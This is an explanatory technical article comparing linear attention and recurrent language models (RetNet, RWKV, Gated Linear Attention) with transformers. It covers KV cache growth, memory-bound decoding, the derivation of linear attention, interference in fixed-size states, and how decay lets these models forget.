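# Linear attention and recurrent language models: constant cost per token, and how their quality compares with transformers

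## Why does each new token cost a transformer more than the one before?

Most large language models built since 2017 are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced that year for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or a piece of a word) and goes through the whole record again for each new one. The record grows with the text, so each token takes a little more computation than the last. The difference is negligible in a short chat, but in a session over a large codebase the record can take up more memory than the model itself. Linear attention models and recurrent language models, which compete with transformers, avoid this growth by using a memory of fixed size. That memory cannot hold everything in a long text, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

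### Softmax attention

A language model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. Serving software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model turns each token into a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens.

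For attention, the layer multiplies the vector of token $t$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key works like a label for the token, and the value holds the content that other tokens can receive from it. To compute its output for token $t$, the layer matches $q_t$ against the keys of all tokens up to $t$ and averages their values according to the match:

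$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}\; v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ gives each token a score, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. The exponential and the sum in the denominator, together called the softmax, turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Full attention is softmax attention that compares each token with every earlier one.

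The weights depend on each token's query, so the layer can't reuse the average for token 1,001 when it processes token 1,002. It has to use all the keys and values again.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A transformer serves a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, and arithmetic is often the bottleneck. In decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes decoding as inherently sequential and therefore limited by memory.

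A token in a language model attends only backwards, so its keys and values stay the same when later tokens arrive. The model could recompute them at every step, at the price of a fresh pass over the whole text for each new token. Serving software stores them instead, and this store is the KV cache. It needs no room for old queries, since each layer uses a query only once. Its size follows from counting:

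$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and "KV heads" counts the separate key-value pairs that a layer stores per token.

Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 8 KV heads (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), with a head dimension of 128. If it uses 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, of cache. The model's weights, its learned numbers, take 16.06 GB according to Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. Each decoding step has to read the weights and the cache once, so the table adds their sizes. Its last column divides the sum by 3.35 TB per second, the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

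| Tokens in the text | KV cache | Weights plus cache | Shortest possible time per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1 GiB | 17.1 GB | 5.1 ms |
| 128K | 16 GiB | 33.2 GB | 9.9 ms |
| 1M | 128 GiB | 153.5 GB | 45.8 ms |

At 128K tokens, the cache for a single conversation is slightly larger than the model. At a million tokens, it is more than eight times as large as the model and doesn't fit in the 80 GB of memory on one H100. The cache in the last row therefore needs several chips or a smaller number format.

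### Why memory traffic sets the pace

To decode each token, the model must read its weights, which stay the same size, and its cache, which keeps growing. The table counts bytes and leaves out arithmetic because the arithmetic units spend most of a decoding step waiting for data. For one conversation, each two-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it needs to fetch a byte. Attention performs only eight operations per byte, even when eight query heads share each stored key and value. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has also widened. Ma and Patterson note that from 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

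Providers reduce memory traffic per user by batching, or decoding for many users in the same step. The server then reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it must still read a separate, growing cache for each conversation. Batching therefore shrinks only the fixed part of each user's traffic. By Singh's formula, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model serving one user reads more cache data than weight data only beyond about 122,500 tokens. With 32 users, the threshold falls to 3,800 tokens each, the length of a longish article. On a busy server, then, the growth of the cache matters well before texts become unusually long.

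These figures are calculated, and real systems are slower. Chen timed decoding for single users on four Nvidia chips. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 2,048 tokens of text, the slow L4 reached about 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, and the H100 only 27%. Chen attributes the gap to the time the processor takes to launch each small piece of work on the chip. A technique that removes most of those launches made the H100 1.26 times faster, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. Chen's ratios for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the H100 imply that a step took about 16 ms at 2,048 tokens and about 26 ms at 16,384, although the bytes to read rose by only a ninth. In that software, at least, longer text slowed each step more than the byte count predicts.

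### Quadratic in total, linear per token

Discussions of these models often confuse the computation per token with the total. Under full attention, token number $t$ compares its query with $t$ keys, so the computation per token grows linearly with the length of the text. The total for a text of $n$ tokens is $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, which grows quadratically. This total is the same whether prefill makes the comparisons in parallel or decoding makes them one token at a time. In a recurrent model, the computation per token is constant, so the total grows linearly.

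Linear attention is named for its total work, which grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. When a sequence grows from 128K to 256K tokens, full attention makes four times as many comparisons in total and twice as many for the last token. A recurrent layer does twice as much work in total and the same amount for the last token.

The quadratic term also becomes noticeable only in long texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the arithmetic per token at roughly $2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the length of the text in tokens and $d_{\text{model}}$ the length of a token's vector. In a model of standard proportions, the second term equals the first when $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is twelve times $d_{\text{model}}$,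 or about 49,000 tokens when $d_{\text{model}}$ is 4,096. Below that length, the time to read a prompt looks closer to linear than to quadratic.

### Ways to shrink the cache

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the recent work on attention to quadratic prefill and the growing cache. Many of the remedies keep softmax attention but reduce how much it stores or reads.

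Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, so without sharing, its cache at 128K tokens would be four times as large, or 64 GiB. The loss in quality can be very small. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) reports that converting a large T5 model (an older Google transformer) to eight KV heads reduced its average score on summarisation, translation and question answering from 47.2 to 47.1 and its time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds.

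Multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores one short compressed vector per token and layer instead of the full keys and values. Singh calculates that DeepSeek-V2 needs 69,120 bytes per token, about half as much as the far smaller Llama model above. Both methods reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows with every token.

Sliding-window attention, an idea Vaswani and colleagues raised in 2017, lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The cache stops growing once it reaches the size of the window. A layer cannot directly access anything older than the window, so older information can reach the current token only by moving forward at most one window per layer.

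Sparse attention lets each token attend to a selected subset of the earlier ones. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) distinguishes these methods by whether they keep the other tokens in the cache. Some methods permanently delete tokens, which can cap the cache's size but makes those tokens unavailable if a later question depends on them. Others keep the full cache and select from it again at each step.

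The best-known production system with sparse attention, DeepSeek's, keeps every earlier token in its cache but attends to only some of them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, added a small scoring network, the "lightning indexer", that rates every earlier token, and attention then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek has used sparse attention in every flagship since, up to V4.1. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the attention step takes the same amount of computation at any length. This greatly reduces the computation for long texts, but the computation per token still grows because the indexer rates every earlier token. The indexer does much less work per earlier token than full attention does, but the work adds up in long texts. Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, found that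 at 128K tokens the indexer's scan takes two thirds of the time on the attention side of a layer. On their server of eight H200 chips, the cache had room for only six requests of that length at once.

### The earlier recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, use the same amount of computation for every token. They read one token at a time and update a fixed-size vector, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new token and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's only record of the earlier text. Before 2017, the standard recurrent network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from the 1990s. Its gates, learned factors between 0 and 1, control how much old memory is kept and how much new information is added at each step.

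The usual yardstick for such models is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Small differences in loss look larger in perplexity. For example, a fall in loss from 3.00 to 2.85, about what Kaplan and colleagues expect from doubling a transformer's parameters, lowers perplexity from 20.1 to 17.3. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

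The LSTM's main disadvantage was in training. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip cannot process all tokens of a training text at once, as it can with a transformer layer. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as the main reason to drop recurrence. The growing computation that attention requires mattered little at the time. For a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, an attention layer needs on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, so attention needs fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$. This was nearly always the case in translation, where sentences had a few dozen tokens and vectors had 512 numbers.

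The LSTM also made poorer use of long texts. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data and compared their predictions at each position in the text. The LSTMs matched the transformers on early tokens but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect of a small memory that fills up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in training compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the factor is about 77. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the finding that the gap widens is better supported than the estimate of 77.

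That result applies to the LSTM as it was before 2017. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute, and that its advantage grows with the length of the text. A model with a fixed-size memory can evidently achieve a good average loss. But the average can be good even if the model does poorly on the few tokens that depend on something much earlier in the text, and the old LSTMs fell short on the later tokens.

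## How does linear attention replace the growing cache with a fixed-size memory?

Linear attention replaces the exponential in the attention formula, so a layer can add its keys and values into a single matrix as they arrive instead of storing them one by one. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) derived the method and pointed out that it turns a transformer layer into a recurrent network.

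### From attention to a running sum

Katharopoulos and colleagues start from the attention formula and put a general similarity function in place of the exponential:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_j)}$$

With $\mathrm{sim}(q,k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$, this is ordinary softmax attention. The exponential acts on the query and the key together, so the layer has to keep every key for use with later queries.

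Linear attention uses a similarity that splits into two parts, $\mathrm{sim}(q,k) = \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$. The function $\phi$, the feature map, turns a single vector into another vector, and the layer applies it to queries and keys separately. Matrix multiplication gives the same result however the factors are grouped, so the numerator can be regrouped:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \big(\phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t)\big) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top\Big)\, \phi(q_t)$$

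On the left, the layer compares the query with each key and then scales each value. On the right, it first multiplies each value (a column) by its own key (a row), which gives a matrix, the outer product. It adds these matrices up and applies the query once at the end. The sum in brackets doesn't contain the query, so the layer can compute it in advance. This sum is the state $S_t$, and each new token adds one term to it:

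$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

Both $S_0$ and $z_0$ are zero. The vector $z_t$ is the running sum for the denominator, or normaliser. Once the layer has updated the two sums, it can discard $k_t$ and $v_t$.

Later work usually treats the feature map as part of the keys and queries and leaves out the denominator, which gives the short form

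$$o_t = S_t q_t \quad\text{with}\quad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces the recurrent layers of Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, back to these two equations.

### The feature map

In principle, softmax attention fits this scheme too, but its exact feature map would be infinitely long, and so would the state that goes with it. The exponential is a sum of powers, $e^x = 1 + x + x^2/2 + \dots$, and each power of $q \cdot k$ can be written as a dot product of feature maps. For two-dimensional vectors, for example, $(q\cdot k)^2 = \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ with $\phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$. The $n$-th power of a $d$-dimensional dot product involves $d^n$ products of entries, and the full feature map has to include the entries for every power.

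Katharopoulos and colleagues settled for a simple map that keeps the number of entries in the key unchanged. It replaces each entry $x$ by $x+1$ if $x$ is positive and by $e^x$ otherwise. The result is always positive, so the weights are positive and the denominator can't be zero. The map's slope is never zero, so training can still adjust negative entries.

This map does not closely approximate the exponential. In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) show that linear attention without any feature map corresponds to a single term of the exponential's Taylor series, $x$. They tested how much the missing terms matter in language models of about 300 million parameters. As they added higher powers, the training loss steadily approached that of softmax attention, and the difference was negligible once they had included all powers up to the tenth. When they started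 from the map of Katharopoulos and colleagues instead, extra powers helped but never closed the gap. The missing terms explain the loss in quality, but adding them is impractical because the state for the tenth power would be far too large to store.

### Why later models often drop the normaliser

The denominator makes the weights add up to one, as in softmax attention, but it can destabilise training. *The Devil in Linear Transformer* (Qin, Han and colleagues, 2022) calculates how fast a token's weight changes with its score $s$. This rate is at most 1/4 in softmax attention. In linear attention the bound is $1/(4|s|)$, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero, so a few tokens with tiny scores can produce huge gradients.

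Deleting the denominator without replacing it is worse. In a test by Qin and colleagues, this raised perplexity from 4.98 to 797. Perplexity fell to 4.94 when they instead normalised the layer's output with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. RMSNorm takes little compute and, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes, is already common in open models such as Qwen3. Kimi K3 also normalises the output of each head.

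*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes another difficulty with long texts. Because $z_t$ is a sum of positive numbers, it grows with every token.

Removing the denominator seems to do little harm. When Mongaras and Larson replaced it with a plain vector norm in softmax attention, the loss curve stayed the same. Replacing the exponential with a function that splits into separate query and key terms made the loss clearly worse, whichever normalisation they used.

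### Token 10 and token 10 million

In a linear attention head with 128-dimensional keys and values, the state is a 128 × 128 matrix with 16,384 entries. For each token, wherever it falls in the sequence, the head does 16,384 multiplications to form the outer product and another 16,384 to read the state with the query. A full attention head does 128 multiplications to score each token in the cache and 128 to weight its value. The table compares the two for one head with 16-bit numbers, leaving out the exponential and the normaliser.

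| | Token 10 | Token 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, multiplications | 2,560 | 2.56 billion |
| Full attention, cache | 5 KiB | 4.8 GiB |
| Linear attention, multiplications | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Linear attention, state | 32 KiB | 32 KiB |

At token 10, linear attention's state takes more memory than the cache. The cache grows by 256 numbers per token (a key and a value), so it reaches the size of the state after 16,384 / 256 = 64 tokens. For other head sizes, the break-even length is $d_k d_v/(d_k + d_v)$, where $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the lengths of a key and a value. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, include the normaliser and count $d^2 + d$ numbers per head, which moves the break-even point only from 64 to 64.5 tokens.

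In practice the break-even point is somewhat later. The figure of 64 tokens applies only if each attention head has its own keys and values. If four query heads share them, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the recurrent layer keeps a separate state for each of the four, the figure is 256 tokens. The break-even point is also later for memory traffic than for memory size, because a recurrent layer has to write its state back after every token. SemiAnalysis counts about eight bytes of traffic per state entry in Moonshot's software, which stores the state in 32-bit numbers. A 128 × 128 state therefore needs 128 KiB of traffic per token, as much as an unshared 16-bit cache needs at 256 tokens. With either adjustment, the fixed-size memory needs less than the cache after about a page of text.

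*Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, lists the memory that four designs need at 32K tokens for a full layer of a real model. The model of the same name has 7 billion parameters, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers. GDN adds decay and the delta rule to linear attention, but its state is the same kind of matrix, and the layer reads it as $S_t q_t$ without a denominator.

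| Layer | What it stores | Memory per layer | Relative to GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 32 KV heads, 32K tokens | 512 MiB | 485 × |
| Grouped-query attention | 8 KV heads, 32K tokens | 128 MiB | 121 × |
| Sliding-window attention | 8 KV heads, 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB | 15 × |
| GDN | 30 states of 192 × 96 | 1.05 MiB | 1 × |

Many current models already use grouped-query attention, so they would save less than the factor of 485. Olmo Hybrid's GDN layers replace sliding-window layers in the earlier Olmo 3, so the saving there is 15-fold. As the text gets longer, the memory in the first two rows keeps growing, while the memory in the last two stays the same. A quarter of Olmo Hybrid's layers still use full attention, so the whole model's memory also grows, but more slowly.

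The best-known speed figure for linear attention comes from Katharopoulos and colleagues, who reported that their model generated small colour images more than 4,000 times faster than a transformer that recomputed its keys and values for every pixel. The advantage fell to 56-fold against a transformer with a KV cache, which they tested in the appendix. When each model generated one image at a time on a GPU, linear attention took 61 seconds and the cached transformer took 70. Most of the 56-fold gain therefore came from the larger batches that linear attention's small state makes possible.

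### Storing and reading pairs

The state works as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and returns the value when it receives the key. A small example with two-dimensional keys, no feature map and no normaliser shows how. Suppose the layer stores the value (4, 2) under the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 5) under the key (0, 1):

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

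A query equal to the first key, (1, 0), picks out the first column and returns exactly the value the layer stored, (4, 2). This works because the keys are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero.

Now suppose the second key is (0.6, 0.8). It still has length one, but its dot product with the first key is 0.6:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.6&0.8\\5&4\end{pmatrix}$$

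The same query returns (4.6, 5). The error, (0.6, 3), is 0.6 times the other value. The matrix doesn't record which part of the result comes from which pair, so the layer can't subtract the error afterwards.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, write the general case as a signal plus noise:

$$S_t k_i = v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)$$

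The second term is interference. It vanishes only if all keys are orthogonal, and a $d_k$-dimensional space can contain at most $d_k$ orthogonal keys. In the two-dimensional example, a third key would overlap with at least one of the others. For $N$ pairs with random keys, Zhong and colleagues estimate the noise-to-signal ratio at about $N/d_k$, so with 128-dimensional keys the noise is as strong as the signal at about 128 pairs. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) also finds a limit proportional to the key dimension.

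Training can spread keys out better than chance, but it can't get past the limit. Schlag and colleagues trained small models to store between 20 and 600 random key-value pairs and return the value for one of the keys. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When feature maps expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions, errors began at close to those numbers of pairs.

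A longer feature map therefore increases capacity, but the state grows in proportion. *Kernelized Linear Attention* raises the limit to the order of $d_k^2$ pairs with a map that squares the match between two keys. If such a map turns a 128-dimensional key into all 16,384 pairwise products of its entries, the state has about 2.1 million numbers per head and is smaller than the cache only after 8,192 tokens.

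These limits apply to the pairs in one head, and a model has many heads and layers. A head also need not store every token, since it can write a value close to zero for an unimportant one. Trained models may also use less than their full capacity. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested newer recurrent designs, including GDN, and found them weak at retrieving a continuation by matching the text before it. A representative model could not copy reliably from its input after ordinary training, but after fine-tuning on copying it reproduced long passages accurately. Some of recurrent models' weakness at recall therefore comes from how they are trained.

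### Fast weights

Memories made of outer products are much older than the transformer. *Direct access attention* (2026) identifies the sum $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ with the correlation matrix memory that James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972, and notes that its capacity limit of about $d_k$ pairs is a classical result. Those early memories associated given patterns by a fixed rule, whereas a network with linear attention also learns which keys and values to write.

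Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, used a pair of networks. A slow network learns by gradient descent. At each time step, it reads the input and changes the weights of a second, fast network. These changing weights serve as short-term memory. In one version, the weight from unit $a$ to unit $b$ changes by the product of two outputs of the slow network, $\Delta w_{ab} = s_a s_b$. Over all weights, this change is an outer product of two sets of outputs, with one set acting as the key and the other as the value.

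The experiments were tiny. In one, the system had to remember which of three slots a driver had parked a car in, despite distracting random inputs. A simpler version, whose slow network had a separate output for each weight, learned this within 6,000 time steps. The outer-product version learned to signal the first event B after an event A within 800 steps. Schmidhuber argued for storing information in weights because a network has many more weights than units. The same argument favours linear attention over the older recurrent networks. An LSTM layer with 128 units has a memory vector of 128 numbers, while a single linear attention head with 128-dimensional keys and values stores 16,384.

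Thirty years later, Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention and the outer-product version of fast weights are the same mechanism, apart from normalisation. The slow weights are the trained matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the fast weights are the entries of $S_t$. This equivalence drew attention to the state's limited capacity and the lack of a way to correct what is already stored in it.

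### Why the plain version trailed softmax attention

The first linear attention models did well on some tasks but trailed softmax attention on speech and language. Katharopoulos and colleagues found that their models came close to softmax attention on images of handwritten digits, but in speech recognition they got 8.1% of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 5.1% for softmax attention. Schlag and colleagues trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles. At 40 million parameters, the transformer reached a perplexity of 34.1 and the linear attention model 38.3 (lower is better). At 90 million, the perplexities were 29.6 and 33.0. The smaller models had 16-dimensional keys and read 256 tokens at a time, far more than a linear attention state of that size can store without interference.

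*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls interference the central failure that later designs try to address. Interference affects softmax attention much less. Zhong and colleagues estimate that with random 128-dimensional keys, the noise would equal the signal at 128 pairs in linear attention, but only at about 900 million in softmax attention. Real models don't get near that number. In a retrieval test by Schlag and colleagues, softmax attention outperformed every linear variant but had trouble converging with more than 500 pairs.

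The weights of linear attention are also diffuse, and the model can't easily sharpen them. In the example with overlapping keys, the two scores are 1 and 0.6, so after normalisation the right value gets 62.5% of the weight and the wrong one 37.5%. Softmax attention gives them 60% and 40% (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$). But if the model makes the query ten times longer, the scores become 10 and 6, and softmax attention puts 98% of the weight on the right value. Linear attention still gives 62.5% and 37.5%, because normalisation cancels the factor of ten.

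In trained models, Qin and colleagues found that softmax attention concentrated on nearby tokens, whereas linear attention spread its weights over the whole sequence even in early layers. Perplexity fell from 4.98 to 3.76 when they restored softmax attention in only the early layers. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) analyses an extreme case, in which the answer depends on a single token somewhere in the sequence. As the sequence grows, the error of linear attention approaches that of a predictor that ignores the input, while softmax attention can solve the task at any length. The analysis uses linear attention without normalisation, so the result may underestimate models that normalise their output.

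Finally, plain linear attention adds every token to the state and never removes anything, so old material keeps interfering with new material. Schlag and colleagues tested this by carrying the state over from one segment of text to the next instead of starting each segment with an empty state. Despite the extra context, the 90-million-parameter model's perplexity worsened from 33.0 to more than 260. A model with the same state size and the delta rule reached 29.4 in the same test, so the failure came mainly from the purely additive update.

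## How do RetNet, RWKV and Gated Linear Attention forget?

Decay is the simplest way to keep old material from piling up in the state. Before adding a new token, the layer multiplies its old state by a factor between 0 and 1. RetNet, RWKV and Gated Linear Attention all do this, but they differ in how many separate factors a layer has and in whether the factors depend on the text. *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the whole family by whether a model uses the same factors for every text or computes new ones for every token.

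### RetNet: one fixed factor per head

RetNet comes from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, added a single number $\gamma$ to the update of linear attention:

$$S_t = \gamma\, S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The layer still multiplies the state by the query to get its output. After $n$ more tokens, a stored pair has weight $\gamma^n$, so its half-life is $\ln 2 / (-\ln \gamma)$ tokens.

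The example with overlapping keys from the previous section shows what this gains and what it costs. The layer first stores (4, 2) under the key (1, 0), then (1, 5) under the key (0.6, 0.8). With $\gamma = 0.5$, the state is

$$S = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\3&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.6&0.8\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

A query for the newer pair returns (2.2, 5.6) instead of the stored value (1, 5). Without decay it would return (3.4, 6.2), so decay halves the error. A query for the older pair returns (2.6, 4). Its own value now contributes only (2, 1), but the newer pair still adds an error of (0.6, 3). Decay makes recall of recent pairs more accurate but weakens older ones.

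Decay also limits the noise. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the noise in plain linear attention grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs. With decay, each older pair adds noise in proportion to the square of its weight, and the sum of these squares stays bounded however long the text is. For $\gamma = 1 - 1/32$, the older pairs together never add more noise than about 15 pairs at full strength would.

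Each RetNet head has its own factor, which the designers set by formula and training never changes. The default is $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-5-i}$ for head number $i$, counting from zero. With eight heads, the half-life roughly doubles from one head to the next:

| Factor | 1 − 1/32 | 1 − 1/64 | 1 − 1/128 | 1 − 1/256 | 1 − 1/512 | 1 − 1/1024 | 1 − 1/2048 | 1 − 1/4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
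| Half-life in tokens | 22 | 44 | 88 | 177 | 355 | 709 | 1,419 | 2,839 |

The language models that Sun and colleagues trained forgot faster. Their decay factors ranged from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, so the longest half-life was about 355 tokens. By the end of a 2,048-token training text, the head with the slowest decay retained the first token at less than 2% of its original strength. This seems to have done little harm at that length. When the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, RetNet's perplexity improved from 12.14 to 11.98, and the transformer's from 12.56 to 12.35.

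In tests with 200-million-parameter models, the full RetNet reached a perplexity of 26.05. Giving all heads the same decay factor, 127/128, raised it to 27.02, and removing decay altogether raised it to 27.86. Varying the decay across heads therefore helped about as much as adding uniform decay. But the older linear transformer scored 40.24 in the same tests, so most of RetNet's lead over it came from something other than decay. For instance, removing the gate on the layer's output raised perplexity as much as removing decay did.

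### RWKV: a learned factor for every channel

RWKV, short for "receptance weighted key value", is an open-source project started by Bo Peng. Its fourth version, which Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) describe in *RWKV*, has no matrix state. Each channel, meaning each entry of the layer's vectors, keeps its own running average. For one channel, with every symbol a single number:

$$wkv_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} m_i v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} m_i}, \qquad m_i = e^{k_i}\,(e^{-w})^{\,t-1-i} \ \text{ for } i<t, \qquad m_t = e^{k_t}\, e^{u}$$

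Here $m_i$ is the weight of token $i$. The decay factor is $e^{-w}$, and training sets it separately for each channel. The term $e^{k_i}$ depends on token $i$ and raises or lowers its weight in the average. The bonus $u$ applies only to the current token, so a channel can weight it differently from earlier tokens, whose weights decay. The layer then multiplies the average by $\sigma(r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the "receptance" and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

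These weights don't depend on a query. A channel's average can give more weight to the recent tokens that mattered, but the current token can't change their relative weights. It can only control how much of the average passes through.

In return, the memory is tiny. The layer updates the numerator and denominator with every token:

$$a_t = e^{-w} a_{t-1} + e^{k_t} v_t, \qquad b_t = e^{-w} b_{t-1} + e^{k_t}$$

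A third number is used to prevent overflow, and two more store the channel's most recent inputs, for a total of five numbers per channel. The largest RWKV-4 model, with 14 billion parameters, has 40 layers of 5,120 channels, so it carries about a million numbers from one token to the next. The KV cache of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model holds that many after 16 tokens.

The trained decay factors differ between layers. In a 169-million-parameter model, Peng and colleagues found many factors close to 0 in the first layer, so those channels use little more than the current and previous tokens. In the last layers, several factors were close or equal to 1, so those channels hardly forget. Part of this pattern was already present in the starting values.

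RWKV also has a very short memory called token shift. Before computing keys, values and receptances, the layer mixes each token's vector with the previous token's, in proportions it learns for each channel. This helps a model continue a phrase it has seen before. Suppose the name Ada Lovelace appears early in a text. If a layer with a matrix state takes its key from the previous token and its value from the current one, it stores "Lovelace" under the key "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a matching query retrieves "Lovelace".

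Versions 5 and 6 do have a matrix state. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, divided the channels into heads of 64 and gave each head a 64 × 64 matrix. They dropped the denominator and normalised each head's output instead. In version 5 (Eagle), the update and the output are

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(w) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = \big(S_{t-1} + v_t (u \odot k_t)^\top\big)\, r_t$$

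$\mathrm{Diag}(w)$ is the diagonal matrix of decay factors, so each column of the state, which belongs to one key channel, decays at its own learned rate. The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The receptance $r_t$ now acts as a query. The state has grown from 5 to 66 numbers per channel, 64 of them for the matrices and two for token shift.

The larger state appears to help with recall. In *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave models a synthetic test that required them to repeatedly recall which token had followed a given one. Models with matrix-valued memories did better than RWKV-4.

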